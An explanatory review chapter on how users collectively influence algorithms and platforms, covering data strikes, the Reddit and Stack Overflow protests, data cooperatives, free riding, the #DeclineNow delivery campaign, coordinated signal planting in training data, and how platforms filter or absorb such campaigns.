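Website owners have already withdrawn a noticeable amount of text from language models, mostly by instructing AI companies' crawlers not to collect it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on performance by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Respecting the opt-outs removed 8% of the text. The model trained without those sites averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.5% for the model trained on everything.

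The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, and the average was still 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish news, so a newspaper that withdraws its own pages can't remove every copy of its reporting. After the filtering, some documents still contained long passages that matched *New York Times* articles.

Biomedicine was different. Medical publishers were prominent among the sites that had opted out, and adding their pages late in training noticeably improved the model's medical knowledge. This fits the film simulations, in which a strike had the most effect on a topic for which few others could supply the data. But the publishers had not coordinated, and the model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how a joint withdrawal would affect the largest systems.

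Data strikes may also become less effective over time, as models improve by learning from other data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for particular skills while models kept learning from everything else. A chess model that had never been trained to respond to check ranked the legal responses almost as well as one that had. When the researchers restored the missing signal, chess models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model would have needed to learn the skill, or 3% to 8% if the steps for restarting training are included. Models needed less data the more they had improved in the meantime.

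They found the same pattern when they removed most documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers removed the data in these cases, rather than users on strike, but the result suggests that a company that refuses to concede and later gets the data back could quickly recover the lost performance. A temporary strike would then have leverage only while it lasted.

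### A community's own model

People who are dissatisfied with a chatbot could use their conversations with it to train another one. Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tested this with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's output. The large model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and the small one was T5-base. They used four sets of questions to represent four communities. One set covered mathematics, two covered different kinds of multiple-choice general reasoning, and one had true-or-false questions.

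For the two general-reasoning communities, the small model did much better when it learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its answers. For the other two, the reasoning made little difference. Short summaries worked about as well as detailed steps, so contributors might be able to leave out private details without making their data less useful.

All four communities got better results on their own questions when they pooled data with another community. But their data had to cover the kinds of question being asked, because a model trained only on multiple-choice questions failed on true-or-false ones, and vice versa. The mathematics community gained the most from pooling, and Libon and colleagues warn that such uneven benefits could make the others less willing to cooperate.

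They argue that European and Quebec law may entitle users to take this material with them, since both give people the right to receive their personal data in machine-readable form and pass it to another provider. Prompts, answers and intermediate reasoning could all count as personal data. The argument is weaker for some conversations, such as a request to solve an equation, which may reveal nothing about the person who made it.

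No real community took part in the experiment, and the questions came from public benchmarks, which are tidier than real conversations. The provider could also make its output less useful for training other models. Libon and colleagues left that countermeasure for future work.

### The Reddit blackouts

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion groups, called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. In July 2015, after the company dismissed a popular employee, the moderators of 2,278 subreddits closed them to the public. They wanted better tools and better communication with the company. In the Social Media Collective's *How do users take collective action against online platforms?* (2016), Nathan Matias, who later ran the experiment on r/worldnews, judged that they had succeeded. He compared the closed subreddits with 52,735 that had been active the month before, and found that about one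 in 23 took part. Subreddits were more likely to join if they had more moderators, or if their moderators had more work and riskier work.

The company responded quickly. On 3 July, SiliconANGLE (2015) quoted co-founder Alexis Ohanian telling moderators that communication with them "needs to improve dramatically". He promised to work closely with them and asked for the site to get back to normal. The promise addressed what the moderators had asked for but had not yet led to any change.

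In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for large-scale access to its content. Its chief executive said the main reason was the free use of Reddit comments to train language models. The charges also made independent mobile apps such as Apollo too expensive to run, and some moderators relied on those apps. Almost 7,000 subreddits went private in protest on 12 June, and blackouts continued on and off for the rest of the month, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment run on Reddit at the time. Reddit kept the charges, and the apps shut down on 1 July.

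Both blackouts withheld new posts and hid old ones from readers. But Reddit still had the old posts, which became visible again when the groups reopened. The pressure came mainly from lost visits and disruption, as in a boycott, rather than from depriving models of training data.

The departures that followed were closer to a true data strike. In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) tracked 9,125 people who had posted in the independent apps' own subreddits, comparing February to May 2023 with August to November. The average number of them active each day fell by 22%, and their comments fell by 16%. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45%. In the ten subreddits the group used most, the total number of daily users stayed at about 127,000.

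The independent apps didn't show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit lost comments but no advertising income when their users left. Users who switched to the official app became more valuable to the company. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that closing the apps earned Reddit $16–18 million a year, assuming the people in their sample were typical. Reddit also sold access to its content to companies that train language models, in deals worth more than $200 million over three years. Much of that content was the archive that the blackouts had hidden from the public for a few weeks.

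The 2023 blackout involved about three times as many subreddits as the 2015 one but won less. The demands probably explain much of the difference. In 2015 the moderators asked for attention and tools, which the company could easily promise, while in 2023 they asked it to give up a new source of income. *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) also describes a shift in power between the two protests, as Reddit grew from a loosely run niche site into a global company with standardised rules.

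### Stack Overflow and Bluesky

The concessions that communities win through collective action have often proved temporary, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), a study of the 2023 strike by moderators and contributors at the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The strike grew out of a conflict over how the network should respond to language models.

A year later, in May 2024, the company announced that OpenAI would use content from Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, and some contributors deleted or overwrote their own answers in protest. The company restored answers and suspended accounts, and the agreement with OpenAI went ahead. The contributors had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence that they couldn't revoke, so the company could restore the text without their consent, and deleting it gave them no leverage.

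People who move from X to Bluesky, a smaller social network, withhold their future posts from one company and give them to another. Libon and colleagues cite such moves as examples of conscious data contribution, although a move fits the definition only if the person intends to strengthen Bluesky at X's expense. Users' old posts stay on X unless they delete them. Anyone can collect posts from Bluesky, so moving there doesn't keep new posts away from AI developers.

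It is also unclear how long such moves last. Waltenberger and colleagues review earlier research on people who left Twitter (now X) for Mastodon after Elon Musk bought the company. Many used both services for a time and then went back, and academics returned because they found no suitable alternative. People who post the same things on both networks help Mastodon but withhold nothing from X. When people leave one by one, for their own reasons, they also make no common demand that X could meet.

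### What deletion leaves behind

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for public health research. California has a similar law. These rights let strikers remove past data as well as withhold new data, but deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, because the model's parameters stay the same.

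The effect of deleting data then depends on when the company retrains its model. If a music service retrains its recommender every night, a deleted listening history may stop affecting recommendations by the next morning. If a company trained a language model a year ago and still sells it, the deletion has no effect until the company releases a new version. Vincent and colleagues use the term "data laundering" for keeping a model after deleting the data behind it. Regulators can prevent this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But the commission was punishing a privacy violation, not acting on an ordinary user's request.

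A site that opts out of AI training today may remain in older collections of web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, has pages dating back to 2008 and respects a site's instructions only as they stood when it visited. *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented language model, was trained on such collections after its developers removed sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. Other developers could do the same, so the obstacle is willingness more than technology.

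Unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it loses specific material, could spare companies the cost of retraining, but it remains imprecise. In tests reported in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), one method made Llama 3.1 8B lose more than half of its ability to reproduce text it was supposed to keep, but at most 29% of its ability to reproduce text it was supposed to forget. Only the largest of the six models tested consistently lost more of the text it was supposed to forget than of the text it was supposed to keep.

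### Cooperatives and collective bargaining

A strike needs somebody to call it and somebody with the authority to end it in return for a concession. A data cooperative is a membership organisation that could do both. In *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022) propose one that charges dues and provides software. Their prototype reorders search results using labels for features of web pages, such as pop-ups and cookie banners. It gives more weight to a source of labels if that source agrees with the member's own labels. If many members ranked pages with needless cookie banners lower, publishers would have a reason to remove the banners.

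The prototype directs attention, so it works more like a continuous, mild boycott than a strike, though Malchik and Feigenbaum expect cooperatives to coordinate strikes and data contributions too. Unlike a strike, the prototype gives people a reason to join early, because members get cleaner search results even while the cooperative is too small to influence anyone.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues more broadly that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should negotiate as groups. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. A single writer who refuses a company's terms loses the fee, and the company finds a substitute. An organisation that represents a whole profession could hold out for payment, limits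 on how companies use the data, or reports on what they did with it.

If such an organisation succeeded in bargaining jointly over data, it might break competition law, which generally forbids sellers to fix terms together. The three authors therefore ask governments for "safe harbor" rules that would protect this bargaining. They consider regulation alone too slow and too exposed to lobbying by AI companies. They also think openly available models wouldn't solve the problem if the best models stay closed or only rich companies can profit from the open ones.

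The experiments on opt-outs suggest a harder obstacle. If removing more than a thousand news publishers barely changes a model's scores, a union of news publishers has little leverage, at least for general knowledge. It would have more leverage with current news, which archives don't yet contain, and medical publishers already seem to hold material whose absence weakens models. Vincent, Prewitt and Li also advise producers to block other ways for companies to get the same material without negotiating.

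Both sides would need to know what the data are worth. Retraining a large model without one group's contribution could measure this, but is usually too expensive. *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024) proposes making a model unlearn the government's web pages and then checking how much worse it answers citizens' questions. But if unlearning also damages the model's knowledge of other texts, part of the decline will come from that damage, and the estimate of the pages' value will be too high.

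A bargaining group must also control access to what it is selling. Reddit's users wrote the comments, but the company controlled the archive and negotiated the licensing deals.

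## Free riding, mistakes and rival groups

If a union of writers wins limits on how AI companies use published text, writers who never joined will probably benefit too. Benefiting from a collective's effort without contributing to it is called free riding, and if too many people do it, the effort never starts. Even after a group has formed, its members may carry out the plan badly, or another group may want the opposite from the same system.

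### Why people leave the work to others

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people have a reason to stay out of collective action when taking part requires some sacrifice, even if only the effort of changing a habit, the benefit reaches people whether or not they contributed, and one more contributor makes no noticeable difference. Someone who stays out avoids the sacrifice and loses nothing, so each person prefers that others act, even if everybody would gain from acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution. If one person pollutes less, nobody, including that person, notices the difference in the air, which is why governments pass laws to make people pollute less.

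According to Cosma Shalizi's reading notes on *Collective Action*, Olson also explained why people skip union meetings but vote overwhelmingly to make membership compulsory. Attending a meeting burdens only the person who goes, while compulsory membership makes everyone else contribute too.

The assumption that one person makes no difference fits large platforms well, since each user supplies a tiny share of the data. It is much more accurate for some campaigns than for others to assume that outsiders get the full benefit.

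### When joining pays

Hardt and colleagues put the argument into a formula. Joining costs c. Members get a benefit equal to the collective's success, S(α), and outsiders get a share γ of that benefit. Joining pays if S(α) − c is greater than γS(α), which means

S(α) > c / (1−γ).

If c is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5. If γ is 0.95, the threshold is 2, which no collective can reach because success is a probability. The following table shows what each person gets:

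| Success | Member (c = 0.1) | Outsider (γ = 0.8) | Outsider (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A collective can sustain itself only if the cost is smaller than 1−γ, the share of the benefit that outsiders miss. With γ = 0.8, members do better than outsiders once success passes 0.5, and the collective can then sustain itself, but with γ = 0.95, outsiders always do better.

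A very small group may be enough to reach a success of 0.5. Under the bound for planting a signal, 0.2% of the population is enough if 0.1% of ordinary data already carries the mark. Until the group reaches that size, its members do worse than outsiders, so they need another reason to take part. Hardt and colleagues suggest that somebody could invest in the group until then. On a service with a million users, fully compensating 2,000 early members would take 200 units, where one unit is what complete success is worth to one person.

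In this model, everyone wants to join once the group passes the threshold, but that is doubtful when people compete. If every freelancer's résumé carried the mark, the classifier would give them all the same label and none would have an advantage. Everyone in the model also bears the same burden and has the same interest in the goal.

### A secret mark and a song that everyone hears

For a secret mark in a résumé, γ is close to 0 because freelancers who don't know about the mark gain nothing from it. With c = 0.1, joining is therefore worthwhile once success exceeds 0.1. If the secret gets out, γ rises to nearly 1 for outsiders who use the mark, and they have no reason to help plant the signal again when the company retrains its model.

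For a promoted song, γ is 1. Fans who did nothing enjoy the artist's success as much as fans who changed their playlists, so the formula predicts that nobody will join. But fans do join such campaigns, partly because adding a song they like to a playlist takes almost no effort. Many also enjoy taking part, so joining is no burden to them, or is even a benefit in itself.

Organisers can also offer participants something that others don't get, which Olson called a selective incentive. Some of the Chinese fan clubs described earlier consider participation when deciding who gets early access to concert tickets. If a fan counts the work as a loss of 0.1 and values the access at more than that, the fan is better off joining, whatever the campaign achieves.

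### Small groups and committed minorities

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that free riding is not inevitable by describing communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. As Karan and colleagues note, she found that small groups of similar people overcome the obstacles to collective action more easily if they can punish members who break the rules. Online campaigns often can't punish them. A fan club, for example, usually can't see who streamed a song, and anyone it expels can come back under another name.

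Groups of similar users may be easier to organise, but they don't necessarily have more influence on an algorithm. Karan and colleagues tested this with MovieLens film ratings. They simulated groups of 10, 20 or 50 users who gave ten films either the highest or the lowest rating, and varied how similar the members' tastes were. Group size had a much larger effect than similarity. Among groups trying to push films down the rankings, those whose members all had similar tastes did worse than more mixed ones.

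Another reply to Olson is that a committed minority may be enough. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues let online groups agree on a name for a picture, then added people who insisted on a different name. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, the rest switched to the new name.

A data collective can often succeed with far fewer people, because it only has to change a model, not the majority's behaviour. In the résumé experiment, less than 0.5% of the data was enough. Marwell and Oliver similarly argued that a few people who care a great deal may contribute everything needed and let everybody else benefit. A small group can plant a rare signal because outsiders' data hardly interfere with it. It is less effective when outsiders can undo the action by accepting what members refuse.

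### Refusing low-paid deliveries

DoorDash drivers face this problem. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the drivers Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos noticed that when one driver declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urges drivers to reject any delivery that pays less than $7. At the time of the report, the minimum pay was $3. The group had more than 26,000 members according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, and 40,000 according to an article quoted in The Rideshare Guy's *DoorDash and Dashers Battling Over Low Paying Orders*. Even 40,000 is less than 1% of the six million drivers that DoorDash reported for 2022. But drivers compete only with others nearby, so a few refusals could raise pay in a small market such as Pennsylvania's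 Lehigh Valley, where the campaign began.

When a driver declines an order, the higher pay usually goes to the next driver. Members gain only if enough other people decline orders before those orders reach them.

Drivers who decline orders can also lose their "Top Dasher" status, since Latu, in *‘Just raise the base!’*, describes a warning in the app that they must accept more than 70% of orders to keep it. Levy gives up this status because he rejects about 99% of the jobs he is offered, according to an article excerpted on Slashdot. Members of the group take pride in a low acceptance rate. The rate also lets them show one another that they are following the rule, which members of most online campaigns can't do.

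### Why too many drivers weaken the action

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. One order arrives every minute, and the app offers it to a random idle driver for $4. Non-members accept any offer, while members decline until the pay reaches $7. Each refusal raises the offer by $0.25, and the app again picks an idle driver at random, possibly the same one. A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and maintenance. Some of these values come from drivers' reports, but the researchers had to estimate others, such as the number of orders.

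With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, 30 drivers can do all the work. If there are no more than 30 drivers, at most one is idle when an order arrives. If that driver is a member, the app keeps offering them the same order until the pay reaches $7. Each driver makes two deliveries an hour, so members earn $6.80 an hour after costs and non-members earn $0.80. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign, so every driver has a reason to join.

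With more than 30 drivers, several are idle at once, and a non-member can take the order before it reaches $7. The pay has to rise 12 times to get there, so a member gets the order at $7 only if the app offers it to members 13 times in a row. This happens 25% of the time if 90% of the idle drivers are members, and about once in 8,000 orders if half are.

The following table shows approximate hourly earnings after costs:

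| Drivers | Members | Non-members | Everyone, without a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, half of them members | $6.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 60, half of them members | just under $1 | over $2 | $0.40 |

In the second case, non-members do most of the deliveries, and earlier refusals have raised their average pay to about $5. Members spend much of their time waiting. They still earn more than they would without the campaign, but each would earn more by leaving the group. Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver always gains from the campaign in the model, because the same number of deliveries brings in more money, but the oversupply of drivers determines who gets that money.

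The result for 30 drivers depends on the app offering a declined order to the same driver again. If the app moved on to other drivers or dropped the order, members would not be sure of getting $7 even when drivers were scarce.

Sigg and colleagues also tested a version in which the app considers only a few nearby drivers. Participants then benefited even when the group was smaller, which fits the founders' experience in a small market. But many gig platforms have far more workers than jobs. One study the researchers cite found 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city.

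As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, small groups have much less power over this kind of matching system than over a model that learns from data. A classifier can learn a rare pattern from a few hundred people, even if everyone else ignores it. In DoorDash's system, a single driver can end the action for an order by accepting it.

### Organising in shifts

The researchers propose that members reduce the oversupply by working at different times. Suppose that 54 of 60 drivers are members and the work requires only 30 drivers at a time. If the members split into three shifts of 18, only 24 drivers are on the road at any time, including the six non-members. Members can then hold out for $7 on every order they are offered, because there are fewer drivers than the work requires.

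Shifts are less useful for a small group because they also reduce the share of active drivers who decline. If 30 of the 60 drivers are members and they work in two shifts, 45 drivers are on the road at a time, and only a third of them are members. In the simulations, as the number of drivers grew, members had to make up a larger share of them before splitting into many shifts helped.

In the model, orders arrive at a constant rate all day. Real orders presumably peak at mealtimes, so drivers on other shifts would have less work. Shifts also need far more coordination than a simple rule about which orders to decline, and members would have to trust one another to stay offline at the busiest times.

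### Did #DeclineNow raise pay?

The campaign's members say they have raised pay across the country, but the article quoted by The Rideshare Guy found no reliable way to measure their effect.

The most specific figures Sigg and colleagues cite come from a test by drivers in a Facebook group. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before costs, or $0.68 a mile. Those who declined low-paying orders earned $21.15 an hour, or $1.26 a mile. This shows that selective drivers can earn more, but not that the campaign raised anyone's pay. A driver who takes only the best orders could earn more even if nobody else declined orders and the offers stayed the same. To measure the collective effect, somebody would have to compare offers in areas with many members to offers in similar areas with few.

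Rejecting low offers doesn't always pay, either. Mission Local (2022) followed a driver who turned down orders worth less than $2 a mile. By 1:32 p.m. he had made $30.63 on three deliveries, and he wondered whether the app was ignoring him because he had declined others. One driver's day is weak evidence of what drivers usually earn.

There is better evidence that refusing a particular order can raise its price. In 2023 the labour activist James Farrar reported that Deliveroo had increased its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 while he refused it for 90 minutes. But the extra £3.16 would hardly make up for 90 minutes without work.

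The campaign did not prevent cuts to the lowest rate. KQED reported that drivers in a later strike said base pay had fallen from at least $3 to as little as $2. WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike* explains that DoorDash showed only part of large tips in advance because drivers repeatedly declined orders without large tips. This makes the $7 rule harder for members to apply, since they can't see an order's full pay before accepting it.

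New drivers are another obstacle. One member of a #DeclineNow group told the researchers that delivery companies keep bringing in people who don't know any better and accept low offers. Some experienced drivers also reject the fixed minimum because conditions differ between regions. Ostrom's communities could teach and enforce their rules partly because the same people met year after year.

### What 30 cases have in common

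Sigg and colleagues also compiled the archive of 30 cases mentioned earlier. Seventeen concern paid work managed by an app or other software, and the rest include song campaigns, engagement pods and Googlebombing. In eight of the 30, people only share information. For example, Uber drivers tell each other in a group chat whether an area with supposedly higher fares is worth driving to. In another 21, people agree on what to do, and the remaining case, about truck drivers, combines both.

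Sharing information largely avoids Olson's problem, because it takes little effort and people who answer questions can expect answers in return. Several of the agreements also benefit their members quickly and directly. Some delivery drivers and restaurants place artificial orders together so that the drivers qualify for bonuses, and members of engagement pods get likes in return for giving them. Uber drivers who log off together to raise fares have a harder problem, since a driver who stays online can collect the higher fares alone.

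The archive shows how varied these methods are but not how often they succeed, because its sources are more likely to mention striking or successful campaigns. One entry, a way of protecting people from facial recognition by posting ambiguous pictures, existed only in theory.

### When members make mistakes

The basic theory of planting a signal assumes that all members follow the plan exactly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with simulated members who made mistakes. They used 20,000 résumés for training. Members were supposed to insert an opening curly bracket every 20 words and change the label to "software developer". Up to half of them used the wrong character or put the right one in random places, and in some runs they also chose a random label.

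When the collective made up 0.5% of the data, mistakes in both the character and the label reduced success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A collective half that size with 10% of members making mistakes did better than the larger one with 40% making mistakes, even though fewer of its members followed the instructions (about 45, compared with about 60). The mistakes therefore gave the model misleading examples, as well as wasting some members' effort.

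*Sync or Sink* contains a bound that separates these two effects. For a perfect classifier, it is

S ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · o · Δ₂ − ((1−α₁−α₂)/α₁) · Δ · ξ.

α₁ is the share of the population that follows the plan, and α₂ is the share that makes mistakes. The overlap, o, is the share of the mistaken data that still carries the right mark. Δ₂ measures how far the target label trails its strongest rival in that data. The last part of the formula is the resistance from everybody else, with Δ and ξ defined as before.

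Suppose 1% of the population joins, 0.1% of ordinary data carries the mark, and Δ is 1. If nobody makes a mistake, the success rate is at least 90%. If 40% of the members use a different mark that has no effect, the guaranteed minimum falls to 83.5%. If a quarter of that 40% instead use the right mark but all choose the same wrong label, it falls to 67%.

In the experiments, collectives of 0.5% or more still did fairly well when members got the label right and only the character wrong. Misplacing the right character did less harm than using a wrong one in the right places. Larger groups could tolerate more mistakes of every kind. An organiser of a small group may therefore gain more from checking members' labels than from recruiting, especially if new recruits are more likely to misunderstand the instructions.

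The simulated mistakes were random and independent. In a real campaign, one unclear tutorial could lead hundreds of people to make the same mistake, which might do more damage. An infiltrator could also spread false instructions.

### Two groups that choose the same symbol

The bound also applies to a rival group if α₂ stands for the rival's size. Karan and colleagues had two collectives each insert its own character into résumés to promote its own target skill. Each could succeed nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but only about 25% of the time in the worst case when the other group was also present.

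In one of these conflicts, the two groups had chosen different characters and different skills, so neither had reason to expect a conflict. But the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, converted both characters into the same unit, so the model received one mark with two competing labels. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

This shows a risk in advising a single group to choose a mark that nobody else uses. Neither of the conflicting characters occurred in the original résumés. Another pair of characters occurred a few times, and the tokenizer distinguished them. Groups using these didn't harm each other, and helped each other slightly when both were small. A group can avoid the problem by checking how the tokenizer treats its mark, but only if it knows which tokenizer the company uses.

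Two groups that used different characters to promote the same skill did not interfere with each other. When they used the same character for different skills, both lost influence. A third group had little effect in one test and a larger effect in another, so a group that succeeds against one rival may not succeed against several.

Karan and colleagues also simulated two groups on the film recommender. Groups that promoted different films helped each other, and so did groups that demoted different films. Because a top-ten list has a fixed number of places, the promoting groups presumably gained places at the expense of films that neither was promoting. But when one group promoted films and the other demoted different ones, each made the other less effective, even though the researchers had chosen groups with tastes as far apart as possible.

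Demoting a film seemed easier than promoting one. A film has to beat nearly all the others to enter the top ten, while a small drop can be enough to push it out. A small group of opponents might therefore undo the work of a larger group of fans.

### Group size against agreement

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* extends the planting bound to any number of groups. For a perfect classifier, a competition penalty lowers each group's bound. The penalty equals the overlap between the groups' signals, multiplied by the combined size of the groups with other target labels and divided by the group's own size. In this version, groups with the same target label don't add to the penalty, but they don't raise the bound either.

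*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also counts the support for a group's target label. It classifies every other group as an ally if its data support that label for the signal, neutral if they don't affect it, or an adversary if they support another label. Allies pool their numbers, neutral groups act alone, and adversaries of equal size cancel each other out.

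Suppose four groups each make up 0.25% of the population, with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1 as before:

| Relation between the groups | Guaranteed success of each |
|---|---|
| Same mark, same label | 90% |
| Different marks | 60% |
| Same mark, four different labels | none |

The framework's simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. Four groups that used the same mark supplied 40% of 500,000 records. Their average guaranteed success was 0.97 when they were of similar size and had the same target label, but close to zero when they had different labels.

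When one large group and three tiny ones had the same label, the average was only 0.25 because the tiny groups had too few records to calculate a useful guarantee of their own. They might still succeed, since the large group was planting the signal for them.

The researchers also compared the guarantees with how trained classifiers performed on artificial data and US census data. A model made of many small decision trees met the guarantee in all 60 tests, but in 17 of them the guarantee was zero or lower, so any classifier would have met it. Logistic regression, a simpler method, fell short in two tests with artificial data because it couldn't represent the pattern well.

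A group that wants to break an existing link between a signal and a label faces more resistance than one that creates a new link. It can't choose a rare signal, and data from people outside any group already support the existing link. Rivals who defend that link therefore start with an advantage.

When several groups act at once, their overall success also depends on how it is measured. The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical city that trains a classifier on neighbourhood records to recommend measures against heat and flooding. Residents of each neighbourhood coordinate their records to get the measure they need, such as trees or rain gardens. If a group of 3,000 people succeeds 90% of the time and a group of 1,000 succeeds 10% of the time, the average weighted by size is 70%, although the worst-served group succeeds only 10% of the time. An organiser who maximises the average may leave the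 smaller neighbourhood without the measure it needs.

A group can calculate its chances only if it knows how much the other groups' data conflict with its own. The platform or a trusted organisation could publish a combined figure without revealing each group's plan. If the group knows only which strategies the others might use, it can average over the possibilities, but the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. A group that knows only the others' size has to assume they all oppose it, which may lead natural allies to give up a campaign they could have won together. Allies can avoid this by sharing their plans, but rivals have little reason to do so.

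## How platforms can resist or absorb collective action

A platform can weaken a collective more than most rival groups can, because it decides which data to use and how to train on them. The bounds for planting and erasing a signal assume that the platform trains on everything it receives. But in practice, it can discard suspicious records, change what it counts, train differently, go back to older data or stop using the feature that carries the signal. It may also do nothing, since campaigns that boost neglected content can improve its recommendations, as Fedorova and colleagues argue.

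### Filtering out a campaign

Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million users plant a signal that 0.1% of ordinary records already carry, with a gap Δ of 1. They are guaranteed about 90% success. The company then introduces a filter that catches 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, which removes the records of 9,000 members and 9,900 non-members. About 980 ordinary records with the same signal remain alongside those of the other 1,000 members, so the guaranteed success falls to 2%.

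A filter can thus defeat a campaign even if most of the records it removes were not part of it. The company also loses little accuracy, since on the flat learning curve described earlier, losing 1.9% of the data raises the reducible error by about 0.2%. Wrongful removals matter more if the company also suspends the flagged accounts under its rules against coordinated behaviour, or if they mostly affect one community, such as fans of a niche singer who really do all play the same songs.

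But catching 90% of the members is optimistic. Bots may be detectable by their new accounts or identical histories, but members of a collective are real people who behave normally most of the time. In the playlist study, each fan's only unusual act was to add one song. Defences against a single attacker may not be enough either, because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, a collective may still have a significant influence on an algorithm that no individual could manipulate.

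Members can also adapt. If the 1,000 who got past the filter had used a mark ten times rarer, their guarantee would be back at about 90%. But a filter would find a rarer mark more easily.

A company doesn't have to identify the participants if it can remove the signal they use, as it could with the dash in the résumés. This is harder when ordinary users produce the same signal. A music service, for example, could ignore the order of songs in playlists, but its recommendations would probably get worse.

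### Changing what counts

Counting each listener only once, as Melon decided to do, weakens small, devoted groups more than large ones. If 100 fans each play a song 50 times, their contribution falls from 5,000 plays to 100, while 5,000 fans who each play it once lose nothing. The rule also discounts repeat plays by people who simply love a song.

A company may find it hard to predict how users will respond to a new rule. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) notes that platforms typically assume people's behaviour reveals their true preferences, even though people may skip something they like to get better recommendations later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) analyses a simple recommender that sorts viewers into types, such as horror fans and comedy fans. A richer set of types should help the platform understand its users, but it can lower the platform's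 payoff when they behave strategically. Both studies concern individuals trying to influence their own recommendations. An organised group could presumably make a change's effects even harder to predict, because many people would alter their behaviour at once.

Delivery companies with more workers than they need can absorb a campaign without changing any rules, as in the model of #DeclineNow. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggests that this explains what real platforms do. But a surplus of workers also shortens customers' waiting times, so it isn't evidence that a company is trying to defeat a campaign.

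### How training can enlarge or shrink a group

Companies can also give records different weights in training. If a company halves the weight of members' records, a group with 1% of the data has the influence of a group with about 0.5%, and its guarantee in the example above falls from 90% to 80%. Ben-Dov and colleagues call this weighted share the effective size, and they showed in 2024 that some training methods change it even when the company doesn't know a collective exists.

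Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall but badly for a small subgroup. Distributionally robust training tries to prevent this by minimising the worst error over a range of possible populations, including ones in which the subgroup is more common. A simple version, called "just train twice", trains one model, finds the records it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model.

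If the extra weight is λ, the first model gets a share e of all records wrong, and it gets a share e_C of the members' records wrong, then the effective size is

α_eff = α · (λe_C + 1 − e_C) / (λe + 1 − e).

Suppose λ is 5 and the first model gets 10% of all records wrong. A collective with 1% of the data is too small for the first model to learn its signal, so the model gets 90% of the members' records wrong. The second round of training then more than triples the collective's effective size, to 3.3%. A collective with 20% of the data is large enough for the first model to learn its signal. If the model gets only 2% of the members' records wrong, the second round shrinks the collective's effective size to about 15%.

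Ben-Dov and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on artificial data and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Simulated members of the collective added a grid to their photographs that was too faint for people to see. Small groups had more success against "just train twice" and a similar method than against ordinary training, but this advantage began to reverse when the group reached about 20% of the artificial data or 10% of the photographs. A company that uses these methods to treat minorities fairly therefore becomes easier for a small collective to influence, while a large collective might do better with fewer active members.

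A third robust method, CVaR-DRO, keeps shifting weight to the data that the model currently handles worst. The company has to decide when to stop training, usually by checking the model's accuracy on a validation set of records kept out of training. Ben-Dov and colleagues simulated a collective with 30% of the training data in a collection of bird photographs. The collective's success swung between almost none and almost complete as training went on. When they stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on a validation set without any altered records, the collective had no success.

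Companies might therefore be able to defend themselves by using validation data from before a campaign. This defence works much less well with ordinary training, where the collective's share of the validation set made little difference. On CIFAR-10, a collective with 10% of the training data succeeded almost completely, while one with 0.1% never exceeded 40% success, even when its members supplied all the validation data.

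### Patterns that a model overlooks

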